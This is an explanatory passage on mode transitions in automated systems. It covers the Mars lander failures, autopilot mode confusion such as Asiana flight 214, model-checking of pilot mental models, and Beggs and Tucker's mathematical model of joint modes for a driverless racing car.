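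The mission's system requirements said that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the team later raised to 40 metres. But nobody copied this rule into the software requirements, so nobody tested for it. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals, but the engineers who reviewed the code two weeks later did not consider them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In June 1998, the team opened the legs with the touchdown software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' output. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

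A test of the 2001 lander revealed the fault. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the software shut down the engines anyway.

### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. It crashed on 19 October 2016 but transmitted data during the descent, so its failure is much better documented. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reports the findings of the inquiry board he chaired as ESA's inspector general. The table combines his timeline with the heights for the parachute and the heat shield from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

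| Time (UTC) | Event | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Software detects entry | Accelerometer readings |
| 14:45:23 | Parachute opens at 12 km | Deceleration |
| 14:46:03 | Heat shield drops at 7.8 km | Timer, 40 seconds after parachute |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on | Timer, 15 seconds after confirmed heat-shield release |
| 14:46:46 | Radar data enter guidance and terminal descent begins | Time limit on a failed check |
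| 14:46:49 | Parachute and back shell separate | Calculated altitude below limit |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start | Back-shell separation |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop at about 3.7 km | Calculated energy below limit |
| 14:47:28 | Impact at about 150 m/s | None |

When the parachute opened, the capsule swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor saturated at its maximum reading and raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the guidance software treated the capsule as turning steadily at that maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

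The software calculated the capsule's attitude, or orientation, by adding up its rotation over time. The false rotation produced an error of about 165 degrees, which made the calculated attitude almost upside down. The engineers had believed that the flag lasted only 15 milliseconds. At 200 degrees per second, for example, 15 milliseconds would add 3 degrees, while a full second would add 200. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

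The error did not affect the next two transitions, which depended on timers, but it made the altitude calculation wrong once the radar was on. The radar measured the distance *r* to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software calculated altitude as *r* cos *θ*, where *θ* was the estimated angle between that axis and the vertical. With *θ* estimated at 165°, whose cosine is about −0.97, the software would calculate an altitude of −3.6 kilometres for a capsule hanging straight down at 3.7 kilometres.

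Schiaparelli's software compared the radar data with the motion sensor data, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, but they also knew that the capsule couldn't land without radar. They had therefore programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after a time limit, and it never checked whether the attitude estimate was wrong.

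In terminal descent mode, a negative altitude satisfied the guards for releasing the parachute and for stopping the thrusters. The thruster guard required low energy. A falling craft's energy per kilogram is *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is gravity, *h* is altitude and *v* is speed. With *h* at −3,600 metres, the first term is about −13,300 joules, so the total was negative unless the capsule was falling at more than 160 metres per second. The thrusters therefore stopped after three seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned burn as 30 seconds. While the capsule was still falling, the software then started the systems meant for use on the ground.

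### Correct logic, impossible data

In both landers, the transition logic worked as designed but acted on data that could not be true. One lander's data indicated that it was standing on the ground while it was still hanging from its parachute at 1,500 metres. Schiaparelli's data placed it 3.6 kilometres underground and upside down, although it was receiving radar echoes that it could not have received in that orientation. Checks for complete and non-overlapping guards would not have found either fault, because the guards gave exactly one result for every input.

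Neither lander's sensors had broken down. Mars Polar Lander's engineers knew that the leg sensors gave false signals, and Tolker-Nielsen found no sign of a malfunction in Schiaparelli's rotation sensor. The software needed a way to detect when a reading, or a value calculated from it, did not fit the situation.

### Four remedies and their costs

A plausibility check rejects values that are physically impossible or very unlikely. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommends checking that altitude is never negative, that it doesn't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second, and that measurements fit the timeline predicted before the flight. These checks need almost no computing power. The craft also needs a planned response when a check fails, since Schiaparelli's software had detected a contradiction and carried on. The inquiry suggests back-up modes, such as one that works out the capsule's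 tilt from the radar. These are expensive because engineers would have to design and test each one for a situation that may never occur. The project had already given up redundant electronics for lack of money.

Limits that are too tight can also reject true readings. Preflight simulations of Schiaparelli's parachute produced rotation rates slightly above 150 degrees per second, and the real rates were higher. A check based on those simulations might have rejected an accurate measurement of the swing.

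Requiring sensors to agree protects against a fault in one of them. However, a disagreement between two sensors does not show which is wrong, and Schiaparelli's designers had chosen in advance to trust the one that turned out to be wrong. A majority vote among three sensors helps only if two don't fail together. In the second test with the 2001 lander, two of the three legs gave false signals that would have counted as touchdowns, so a vote between legs would have stopped the engines too. A vote would also have to wait for a second leg, which could touch down too late on a slope or a rock, because at 2.4 metres per second a lander descends only about 12 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

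The radar could not have contributed to a vote near the ground because it was due to switch off at about 40 metres, according to NASA's description of the planned landing, *Mars Polar Lander*. The craft would then rely on gyroscopes and accelerometers.

Clearing stored signals is the easiest remedy. An extra line in the 2001 lander's software sets the indicator state to false in every 10-millisecond cycle before testing the latest two readings. JPL adds that it would have been better not to read the sensors above 40 metres. The designers had started reading them earlier to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. Clearing removes only old signals, so a new false signal below 40 metres would still stop the engines. Designers also can't clear every stored value. The delivery robot must keep the stored value showing that it is recharging,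 or it would leave the charger too soon.

The fourth remedy is a guard that tests a series of readings instead of only the latest one. Bures, Hnetynka and colleagues propose a language for such guards in *Statistical Approach to Architecture Modes in Smart Cyber Physical Systems* (2015). Their example is a cleaning robot whose battery reading suddenly dips during a steady discharge. With the guard "energy below 20%", the dip would send the robot to its charger too early.

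For a quantity that should be constant over the period measured, their guard compares the average with the threshold and allows for the spread of the readings. The condition "below *c* with 95% confidence" holds when

*m* + *t* × *s*/√*n* < *c*

where *m* is the average of *n* readings, *s* is their standard deviation, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the small sample. Suppose ten battery readings average 10.8 volts and the threshold is 11, so that *t* is 1.83. If *s* is 0.3, the left side is 10.97 and the guard holds. If *s* is 0.5, it is 11.09 and the guard fails, although the average is the same.

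For a changing quantity, the guard fits a straight line to the readings and tests the line's current value. It can also extend the line to predict, for example, whether the battery will still be above 11 volts in two minutes. The uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts, and the confidence level is valid only if the trend continues.

If these guards prove that the battery is low, the robot goes to charge. If they prove that it is sufficient, the robot can clean. If the charge is too uncertain to prove either, a default mode takes over, and the robot accepts only dirty areas close by. A default can hide an oversight, as the cruise control's "otherwise stay in the same mode" rule can, so Bures and colleagues use an automated solver to list the cases where the default applies, for a person to review.

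A few extreme readings can distort an average. A median is more robust, but fitting a trend to medians takes much more computing, which is a drawback for small devices. The proposal includes a worked example but no measurements, so it is unclear how many wrong transitions it would prevent.

The main drawback for a lander is delay. Mars Polar Lander already used a simple test of this kind, which required two consecutive readings. A rule requiring five would have ignored the false signals seen in the leg tests, because five readings span 40 milliseconds and those signals lasted up to 33. But the fifth reading would come 40 to 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, leaving almost no time to stop the engines.

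Statistical guards would have helped Schiaparelli even less. They deal with readings that scatter around the true value, but Schiaparelli's altitude was consistently wrong, so more readings would only have increased confidence in it. The direction of the trend was a clue, because as the capsule sank, *r* shrank and *r* cos 165° rose towards zero, as if the capsule were climbing towards the surface from below ground. The software's comparison already included changes in altitude, so the remedy was to act on the failed check.

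### Safe mode

A spacecraft in orbit or on its way to another planet usually has a safe mode, a simpler fallback mode that takes over when the current mode can no longer be trusted. The craft typically stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. It can wait safely because it will stay in orbit without help. A false alarm may mean losing a few days of observations, so engineers can set the guard to react to small signs of trouble. A craft has no equivalent mode during a landing because it will crash if it stops braking.

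Waiting for instructions works only if a spacecraft has power and can receive them. Mars Polar Lander had a timer that was supposed to switch it to a backup receiver if no commands arrived after landing. While investigating the lander's loss, engineers found that the timer could not run out until a command had arrived through the first receiver. If that receiver had failed, the lander would never have switched to the backup.

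Automatic responses to a fault can also be wrong. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the trouble with Lunar Trailblazer, a small spacecraft sent to map water on the Moon, to a solar-related fault combined with many erroneous fault-management actions on board.

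## Autopilots whose pilots lost track of the mode

Unlike the Mars landers, which had nobody on board to correct a wrong transition, an airliner has at least two pilots. They can correct a wrong transition only if they notice it and know what the new mode does. Pilots who miss the transition or misunderstand the new mode have mode confusion, the problem Ladkin raised in the dispute over the word "mode".

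### How an airliner's modes combine

An airliner's automation has separate sets of modes for roll, pitch and thrust. The roll modes steer the aircraft, for example along a compass heading. The pitch modes raise or lower the nose, and the autothrottle adjusts the engines.

Pitch and thrust together control the airspeed and the rate of climb or descent, and the active modes determine which controls which. In a vertical speed mode, the angle of the nose controls the rate of climb or descent, so the autothrottle has to control the airspeed. In a level change mode, the engines run at a fixed setting and the angle of the nose controls the airspeed, so the aircraft climbs or descends at whatever rate results. A pilot who misjudges the pitch mode may therefore also misjudge what the autothrottle is doing.

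Pilots can dial a single target, such as an altitude, into a control panel or type a whole route into a computer. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five ways to change altitude in a cockpit with both devices. A display in front of each pilot shows the active modes as abbreviations.

An autopilot can change modes at the pilot's command, or on its own when the aircraft reaches a target or nears an unsafe speed. On the Boeing 737-300, if a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for too steep a climb and the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the automation switches to level change mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

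An uncommanded transition can also alter the effect of the pilot's next command. Sarter and Woods give the example of a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target altitude, which put the automation into an "altitude acquisition" mode. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which in that mode activated "open descent", where the engines idle and the automation ignores altitude limits programmed earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know the aircraft was so close to its target, so didn't expect a change of mode. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

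### What pilots of automated airliners knew

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for examples of surprising behaviour by the automation, and 135 replied. They sent 28 reports about mode changes the pilots had not commanded and 38 about how the computer plans and flies a climb or descent. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these numbers do not show how common surprises were. Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered routine tasks but still struggled with unusual situations late in their training.

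In the third study, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step, and one of the four who included it didn't know why it was necessary.

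Fifteen pilots could not name both of the main mode indications that appear during takeoff. When asked how to leave the automatic approach mode close to the runway, seven knew no method and another seven gave some methods that would work and some that would not. Eight pilots tried to start an automatic approach without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

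The experiment was small, and the volunteers described some of their actions instead of carrying them out. A few said they would have held the levers back by hand during the abandoned takeoff, which might have worked. But the errors were not limited to beginners, and some pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. Three others understood how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but didn't apply that knowledge when asked about abandoning one.

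### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of a runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, in 2014. The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777. The pilot monitoring him was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot observed.

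The crew managed the descent badly and were too high five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying selected the "flight level change speed" mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing, but he apparently forgot this. The table compares what he expected with what happened, according to the NTSB investigators' account reported in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015).

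| Event | What the automation did | What the pilot flying expected |
|---|---|---|
| He selects flight level change | Began a climb towards 3,000 feet | Less thrust and a faster descent |
| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle | Autothrottle changed to HOLD and stopped controlling the airspeed | Automation would resume control of the airspeed |
| Airspeed falls too low | Nothing | Autothrottle would restore a safe minimum speed |

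In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, one of the investigators, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing wanted pilots to be able to adjust the thrust for a while without switching the autothrottle off. The 777 also has a "wake-up" function, which engages the autothrottle if the airspeed stays below a minimum for one second, but it doesn't work in HOLD. According to a bulletin from NASA ASRS, the agency's incident-reporting system, some autothrottles wake up in every mode, so the pilot's belief would have been correct on some other aircraft.

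Another mode change could have saved the aircraft. When the autopilot is off, turning off both flight directors, which show pilots where to point the nose, returns the autothrottle to its speed mode. The autothrottle would then have held the selected 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then one back on, but this crew never had both off at the same time.

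The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft sank from 1,500 feet to 86 and slowed from 169 knots to 109. A pilot who glanced at the airspeed at 500 feet would have seen the correct 137 knots, but the aircraft was only passing through that speed as it slowed. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point because they were descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700. The pilot monitoring called out "speed" at 90 feet, according to the NTSB's slides, *Operational Factors*, and added thrust too late.

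### Crew or design

According to the NTSB's finding of probable cause, the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly, and abandoned the landing too late. The NTSB also cited contributing factors, including fatigue, weak supervision by the instructor, and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

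Boeing stressed the crew's part, citing "numerous cues" that the aircraft was slow, low and short of thrust, according to the aviation news service AIN (2014). NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt told the board's hearing that he did not see a problem of crew competence. He thought the pilot expected the aircraft to do something its designers had never intended, FlightGlobal reported.

Cox's evidence supports Sumwalt on the autothrottle. All three pilots in the cockpit told investigators that it should have engaged, and many other 777 pilots did not know about the exception either. Cox still finds it hard to understand why, on a clear day with the runway in full view, nobody acted in the 28 seconds between the airspeed dropping below 137 knots and the crew adding thrust.

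His colleague William Bramble connects the two failures in Rosenkrans's account. People look less often at something they believe a machine is controlling, and the crew were busy with other tasks. The pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to notice the low airspeed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. Mode confusion therefore explains much of the poor monitoring, but not why the aircraft was too high in the first place or why the crew continued when lights beside the runway showed they were too low.

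### Searching for mode confusion in advance

John Rushby, one of the researchers who checked the cruise-control table, proposed a way to find such traps before an aircraft flies. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes the automation as one finite state machine and the pilot's mental model of it as another. Both machines receive the same events, and a model checker searches for a reachable state in which the two do not match.

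His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and the MD-88. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet. The captain had armed an altitude limit, which should stop a climb at the selected altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a level-off mode and disarmed the limit, since the new mode would stop the climb at 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with no limit armed. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

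Rushby's model leaves out numbers such as altitude and speed. The automation has two variables: the pitch mode, with four possible values, and whether the limit is armed. The mental model has one variable, *p*, which is true if the pilot thinks the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the arming button switches *p* on or off, and reaching the altitude switches it off. The level-off mode doesn't appear in the mental model, because a pilot could reasonably regard it as a detail of how the limit works. The two machines agree when

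*p* = (limit armed ∨ pitch mode = level-off)

The search found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Pitch mode | Limit armed | *p* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | False | Yes |
| Pilot arms the limit | Vertical speed | Yes | True | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Level-off | No | True | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | True | No |

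This is the sequence from the simulator. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem while examining a specification by hand, and they suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft holds the selected altitude. When Rushby made this change, the search found a new disagreement. Telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude partway through the climb disarmed the limit but left *p* true. He changed the model so that holding an altitude leaves the limit armed.

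The next search found that pressing the arming button again during the level-off disarmed the limit, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby changed the model so that the button did nothing in that mode, and the search then found no disagreement in the seven states the two machines could reach.

The repaired design could still annoy a pilot. Because the limit stays armed near the selected altitude, the autopilot might return to level-off as soon as the pilot switches it to vertical speed. Leveson and Palmer foresaw this chattering and suggested that the design might need hysteresis.

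### Whether the assumed pilot is realistic

An analyst cannot observe a pilot's mental model and so has to assume one. Rushby argues that this is acceptable because his method is meant to find bad designs rather than to describe any particular pilot. A plausible model, such as one from training materials, is enough to reveal a design that could mislead pilots.

The Asiana evidence partly supports this. Training slides for the 777 demonstrated the wake-up function but did not mention the exception. In a mental model based on those slides, the autothrottle would always wake up, so a search would find the disagreement as soon as HOLD became active. But one instructor told investigators that he had warned students about the exception, including the pilot flying. A model based on that lesson would match the real autothrottle, so the search would find nothing, even though the pilot still made the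 mistake. The same problem arises with the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment who knew how the autothrottle worked but couldn't apply that knowledge.

Rushby says his method does not cover lapses of attention or trouble recalling the right mental model. A disagreement is therefore more informative than a clean result. Rushby did model a forgetful pilot by letting *p* change at random, and found that a light showing whether the limit was armed removed every disagreement after a pilot's action. This assumes the pilot checks the light before each action, but the captain in the simulator moved the control a tenth of a second after the transition, too soon for anyone to read a light and react.

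Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that both analyses of the MD-88 worked backwards from incidents already seen in a simulator, which is easier than finding an unknown problem. Rushby also did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined the search with simulation to find such surprises early in design, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

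### Remedies

Fewer modes would give pilots less to learn, and the NTSB called for a less complex design as well as better training. But pilots do use different modes in different situations. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, 79% of the experienced pilots programmed the computer for an unplanned descent from high altitude, where they had time, but preferred the simpler panel modes near the ground.

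Leveson's list of error-prone design features includes mode transitions without explicit input from the operator. Removing all such transitions would also remove useful ones, such as levelling off at a chosen altitude. At San Francisco, an automatic transition out of HOLD would probably have prevented the crash. A more practical rule is that an automatic transition should not disable a protection the pilot still expects.

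Better displays help only if pilots look at them. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30% to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new mode. None of the three Asiana pilots noticed the change to HOLD. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, some pilots took minutes to notice that a landing signal had been lost, which the display indicated only by removing a symbol. Designers can also continuously show the mode likely to come next, so that pilots can prepare for the change.

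An alarm doesn't depend on where a pilot is looking. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight. In a *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US aviation regulator for design requirements for alerts suited to each phase of flight. The agency explains in its accident report that an alert for landing may need to take into account altitude and engine response time as well as airspeed.

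Sarter and Woods recommend that pilots practise mode transitions in realistic situations and keep doing so after they qualify. The NTSB asked for clearer instruction on the autothrottle and more manual flying. The instructor's warning suggests that telling pilots about an exception is not enough.

### Partly automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars have less training than airline pilots and often less time to react. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites earlier research showing that drivers watch the road less even with modest assistance systems. This resembles the Asiana crew's neglect of the airspeed. It also makes takeover requests less useful, because drivers must be attentive enough to respond.

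In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), 24 drivers overtook other vehicles in a simulator on a two-lane road. The car controlled its own speed and part of the steering. In one mode, the driver and the automation applied force to the steering wheel together. In the other, control of the steering passed between them. The automation sometimes failed without warning, and the drivers had to act to prevent a crash.

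The more the two steering forces conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. The study recommends making it easy for drivers to intervene, showing what the automation is about to do, and making clear who has authority over the steering. It did not measure mode confusion, and a correlation among 24 people cannot show that the conflict caused the feeling. A silent failure also differs from the change to HOLD, which the 777 displayed. After a silent failure, the driver may know which mode the car is in without realizing that it has stopped steering. Researchers could measure mode confusion directly by asking drivers during a simulated journey what the car will do next, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots.

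## A racing car with joint modes

When the autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 changed to HOLD, automatic control of the airspeed ended immediately. Drivers usually change tasks more gradually. A driver approaching a bend still steers along the straight while watching the bend and slowing down for it. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) gives a mathematical model of machines that change mode in this way. Its main example is a driverless racing car that passes from a straight mode to a curve mode through a joint mode in which both are relevant.

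Five of their principles determine how the model works:

- Completeness: at any time, the system is in at least one mode.
- Localisation: each mode collects its own data about the system and its surroundings.
- Combination: when a system is in several modes at once, that situation is itself a mode.
- Quantification: when several modes are relevant, numbers express how relevant each one is.
- Thresholds: numerical limits can determine when the system leaves a mode.

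The combination principle produces the joint modes. A transition from mode *a* to mode *b* involves three modes:

{*a*} → {*a*, *b*} → {*b*}

In the joint mode {*a*, *b*}, the system still operates in *a* but prepares for *b*. If *c* is also a possible next mode, the sequence may be {*a*} → {*a*, *b*, *c*} → {*a*, *b*} → {*b*}. Here the system first rules out *c*, then completes the change to *b*.

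### Points, lines and triangles

Beggs and Tucker represent each basic mode as a point. If two basic modes can apply at the same time, a line between their points represents the joint mode. Three modes that can all apply at once form a filled triangle, and four form a solid tetrahedron. Mathematicians call a figure built this way a simplicial complex.

A joint mode exists only if at least one situation belongs to all of its basic modes. Three modes may overlap in pairs without all three applying together, and the figure then has a triangle's three sides but not its interior. If *n* basic modes all apply together in some situation, every non-empty selection of them is a mode, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 modes. For example, four such basic modes give four points, six lines, four triangles and one solid, for a total of 15 modes.

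In another example, a driver passes children playing with a ball beside the road. The five basic modes are normal driving, collision warning, braking, steering left and steering right. The driver can brake while steering but cannot steer both ways at once, so no joint mode contains both left and right. Normal driving overlaps only with collision warning. This gives six joint modes that combine two basic modes (lines) and two that combine three (triangles). Together with the five basic modes, that makes 13 modes, compared with 31 if all five could overlap.

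### Scores from 0 to 1

A belief function gives each basic mode a score from 0 to 1, and the scores always add up to 1. A mode can have a positive score only in situations that belong to it. The scores fix the system's position in the figure. With three modes at points *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ and scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, the position is the weighted average

*s*₁*P*₁ + *s*₂*P*₂ + *s*₃*P*₃

Scores of 1, 0 and 0 place the system at the first corner of the triangle, where only the first basic mode is relevant. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 place it halfway between the first two corners, and scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 place it inside the triangle. As a first approximation, the right mode is the smallest one that includes every basic mode with a positive score.

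The belief in a joint mode, written *B*, is the sum of the scores of its basic modes. In the last example, the belief in the joint mode of the first two basic modes is 0.8. The moving point can also serve as a display for people, and Beggs and Tucker develop this use in *The dynamics of belief*.

### What each mode contains

Every mode, basic or joint, has its own package of components. A local state space lists the data the mode uses, such as measurements, estimates and orders. An algorithm controls the system while the mode is active. It reaches sensors and actuators through functions that Beggs and Tucker call oracles, Alan Turing's term for a device that answers an algorithm's requests without revealing how it works. Engineers can therefore replace a sensor without rewriting the algorithm. The package also contains a belief function and the maps that pass data to other modes.

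While a mode is active, its algorithm repeats a loop:

1. Read the sensors and update the local data.
2. Calculate the scores.
3. Work out what to do and send instructions to the actuators.
4. Find the most suitable mode, and request a transition if the scores call for one.
5. If the transition fails, carry out an emergency response.

No component holds a complete description of the system. Beggs and Tucker imagine such a description when explaining the mathematics, but they leave it out of the model and doubt that a meaningful one exists for a driverless car in a city. Each mode must estimate the scores from its own data, so the model requires scores to stay the same when data pass from one mode to another, at least where the first mode's algorithm is reliable.

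### Copying and dropping data

Every transition leads to either a larger or a smaller set of basic modes. When a braking car also has to steer left, it passes from {brake} to {brake, steer left}. The joint mode receives a copy of all the braking data, because the designers cannot know in advance which of it will still matter. It also receives empty places for data about what lies to the left of the car.

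Beggs and Tucker (2014), in *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour*, use the example of two toy cars that can collide where their track narrows. The first car's software needs only that car's position *q*₁ and speed *v*₁, except near the narrow section, where it also needs the second car's position *q*₂ and speed *v*₂. As the first car approaches this section, the change of mode turns (*q*₁, *v*₁) into (*q*₁, *v*₁, ?, ?), and finding the two missing values becomes a high priority. The reverse change turns (*q*₁, *v*₁, *q*₂, *v*₂) into (*q*₁, *v*₁), discarding the data about the second car.

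Both kinds of map are partial, meaning they give no result for some inputs. It makes sense to add a basic mode only when it might be needed, and to drop one only when it no longer matters. If a car is braking hard while it steers left, switching to {steer left} alone would remove the braking when the car needs it, and the car would urgently have to return to the joint mode. If the car is braking only lightly, the same switch does little harm.

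A direct request to move from {*a*} to {*b*} fails because neither set contains the other, so the system has to go through {*a*, *b*}. This is useful when a reading is false, as when Schiaparelli's calculated altitude suddenly put it below ground. Such a reading could move the scores from all parachute to all landed in one step. The belief in the current mode would then be zero, so the model would not guarantee any transition, and the request could fail and start the emergency response. The designers would still have to write a response that works for a falling spacecraft.

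Two further rules keep the data consistent. Two quick transitions in the same direction should give the same data as one direct transition. Otherwise, tiny differences in the order of events could leave the system with different data in the same mode. Adding a mode and immediately dropping it should also leave the data unchanged. Beggs and Tucker want these rules to hold as far as possible, but not necessarily exactly.

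### Comfort, panic and tolerance

Each mode has a comfort level, κ, and a lower panic level, π, both between 0 and 1. While the belief in the current mode is above κ, the system does not need to leave it. When the belief is between π and κ, the algorithm looks for a larger mode. When it falls below π, the search becomes urgent, because the current mode may no longer control the system well.

The model guarantees a transition from a mode *X* to a larger mode *Z* when three conditions hold:

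- *B*(*X*) ≥ π, so the current mode has not reached panic.
- *B*(*Z*) ≥ κ, so the new mode should be comfortable.
- Every basic mode that *Z* adds has a score above 0.

Suppose a system is in mode {*a*}, with κ = 0.9 and π = 0.6, and the scores are 0.7 for *a*, 0.2 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*. The system has left the comfort zone but has not reached panic. The joint mode {*a*, *c*} has a belief of 0.8, so it fails the second condition. Both {*a*, *b*}, at 0.9, and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, at 1, satisfy all three conditions. Beggs and Tucker prefer simpler modes, which would favour {*a*, *b*}.

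For a transition to a smaller mode *Y*, the basic modes that the system would drop must together score less than a small tolerance, ε:

*B*(*X* without *Y*) < ε

The system should enter a larger mode before panic, even though the need is less obvious then, because the current mode's calculations become unreliable below the panic level. Beggs and Tucker give the example of software that controls a pendulum with a formula for small swings. At 10 degrees, the true period is only about 0.2% longer than the formula predicts, but at 90 degrees it is 18% longer. If the software waited until the swings were that large, it would use calculations that were already wrong to choose the new mode and supply its first data.

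Even so, designers may allow a transition below the panic level. Beggs and Tucker argue that software should not discard options that offer no guarantee of safety, because people in real emergencies have often reached safety through them.

As with the delivery robot's battery, a single threshold for entering and leaving a mode would cause chattering. In theory, a system could switch infinitely often in a finite time, which engineers call Zeno behaviour. For transitions between {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, the model therefore uses an entry threshold at a positive score η for *c* and an exit threshold at 0. A continuously changing score can cross the gap between them only a finite number of times in a finite period. Beggs and Tucker add that no method can rule out Zeno behaviour in every system.

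### One car on the track

The racing car travels once along a track of length *L*. The first half is straight and the second half is curved. The car cannot reverse, its top speed is 120 km/h, and its software sets the speed directly. The position sensor has no error or delay.

The curve score depends only on the car's position *x*. It is 0 until 3/8 of the track and rises evenly to 1 at 5/8. Between these points,

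curve score = 4*x*/*L* − 1.5

and the straight score is 1 minus the curve score. In straight mode, the comfort level is 0.9 and the panic level is 0.6. The curve score is 0.1 at the comfort level, which gives *x* = 0.4*L*. At the panic level it is 0.4, which gives *x* = 0.475*L*.

The car drives at 120 km/h in straight mode and 80 km/h in curve mode. In the joint mode, its speed in km/h is 80*t* + 120(1 − *t*), where *t* is the curve score.

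| Position (share of track) | Curve score | Straight score | Mode | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Straight | 120 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 1 | Straight | 120 |
| Just past 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Joint | 116 |
| 0.475 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Joint | 104 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Joint | 100 |
| 0.625 and beyond | 1 | 0 | Curve | 80 |

The car has to enter the joint mode between 0.4 and 0.475 of the way along the track. On a one-kilometre track, this stretch is 75 metres long and takes 2.25 seconds at 120 km/h. If the transition fails, the algorithm sets the speed to zero. Curve mode has no exit transition because the race ends there.

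The table also shows a weakness in the choice of scores. The curve starts halfway along the track, so the car enters it at 100 km/h and slows to 80 km/h only after a quarter of the curve. The 2022 example sets no speed limit for the curve, but *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (Beggs and Tucker, 2018) gives 80 km/h as the highest safe speed on a bend in an earlier version of the race. With that limit, the car would be too fast for the first quarter of the curve, even though every score and threshold worked as specified. Starting the rise in the curve score an eighth of the track earlier would correct this.

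The example does not test the protection against chattering, because the car's joint mode has no transition back to straight. If a designer added one at a curve score of 0.05, which the car reaches 0.3875 of the way along the track, the entry and exit lines would be 12.5 metres apart on the one-kilometre track. Position readings would have to jump backwards by more than 12.5 metres to switch the car back to straight.

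The designer should also use the tolerance ε only to permit a return from joint mode to straight mode, with a separate, stricter test to trigger it. According to Beggs and Tucker, a system that has just entered a larger mode can always go back if ε is greater than 1 − π, which is 0.4 for this car. But the curve score is only 0.1 when the joint mode starts, so if the software returned to straight mode whenever the score was below ε, it would do so immediately and the car would chatter between the two modes.

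### Two cars and a narrow passage

Two cars in separate lanes can run the same software without affecting each other. The pair has four basic modes: both cars on the straight, both on the curve, only the first on the curve, and only the second on the curve. The score of each combination is the product of the two cars' individual scores. If the first car is at position 0.5 on the track and the second is at 0.4, the first is equally in both modes, and the second scores 0.9 for straight and 0.1 for curve.

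| First car | Second car | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.45 |
| Straight | Curve | 0.05 |
| Curve | Straight | 0.45 |
| Curve | Curve | 0.05 |

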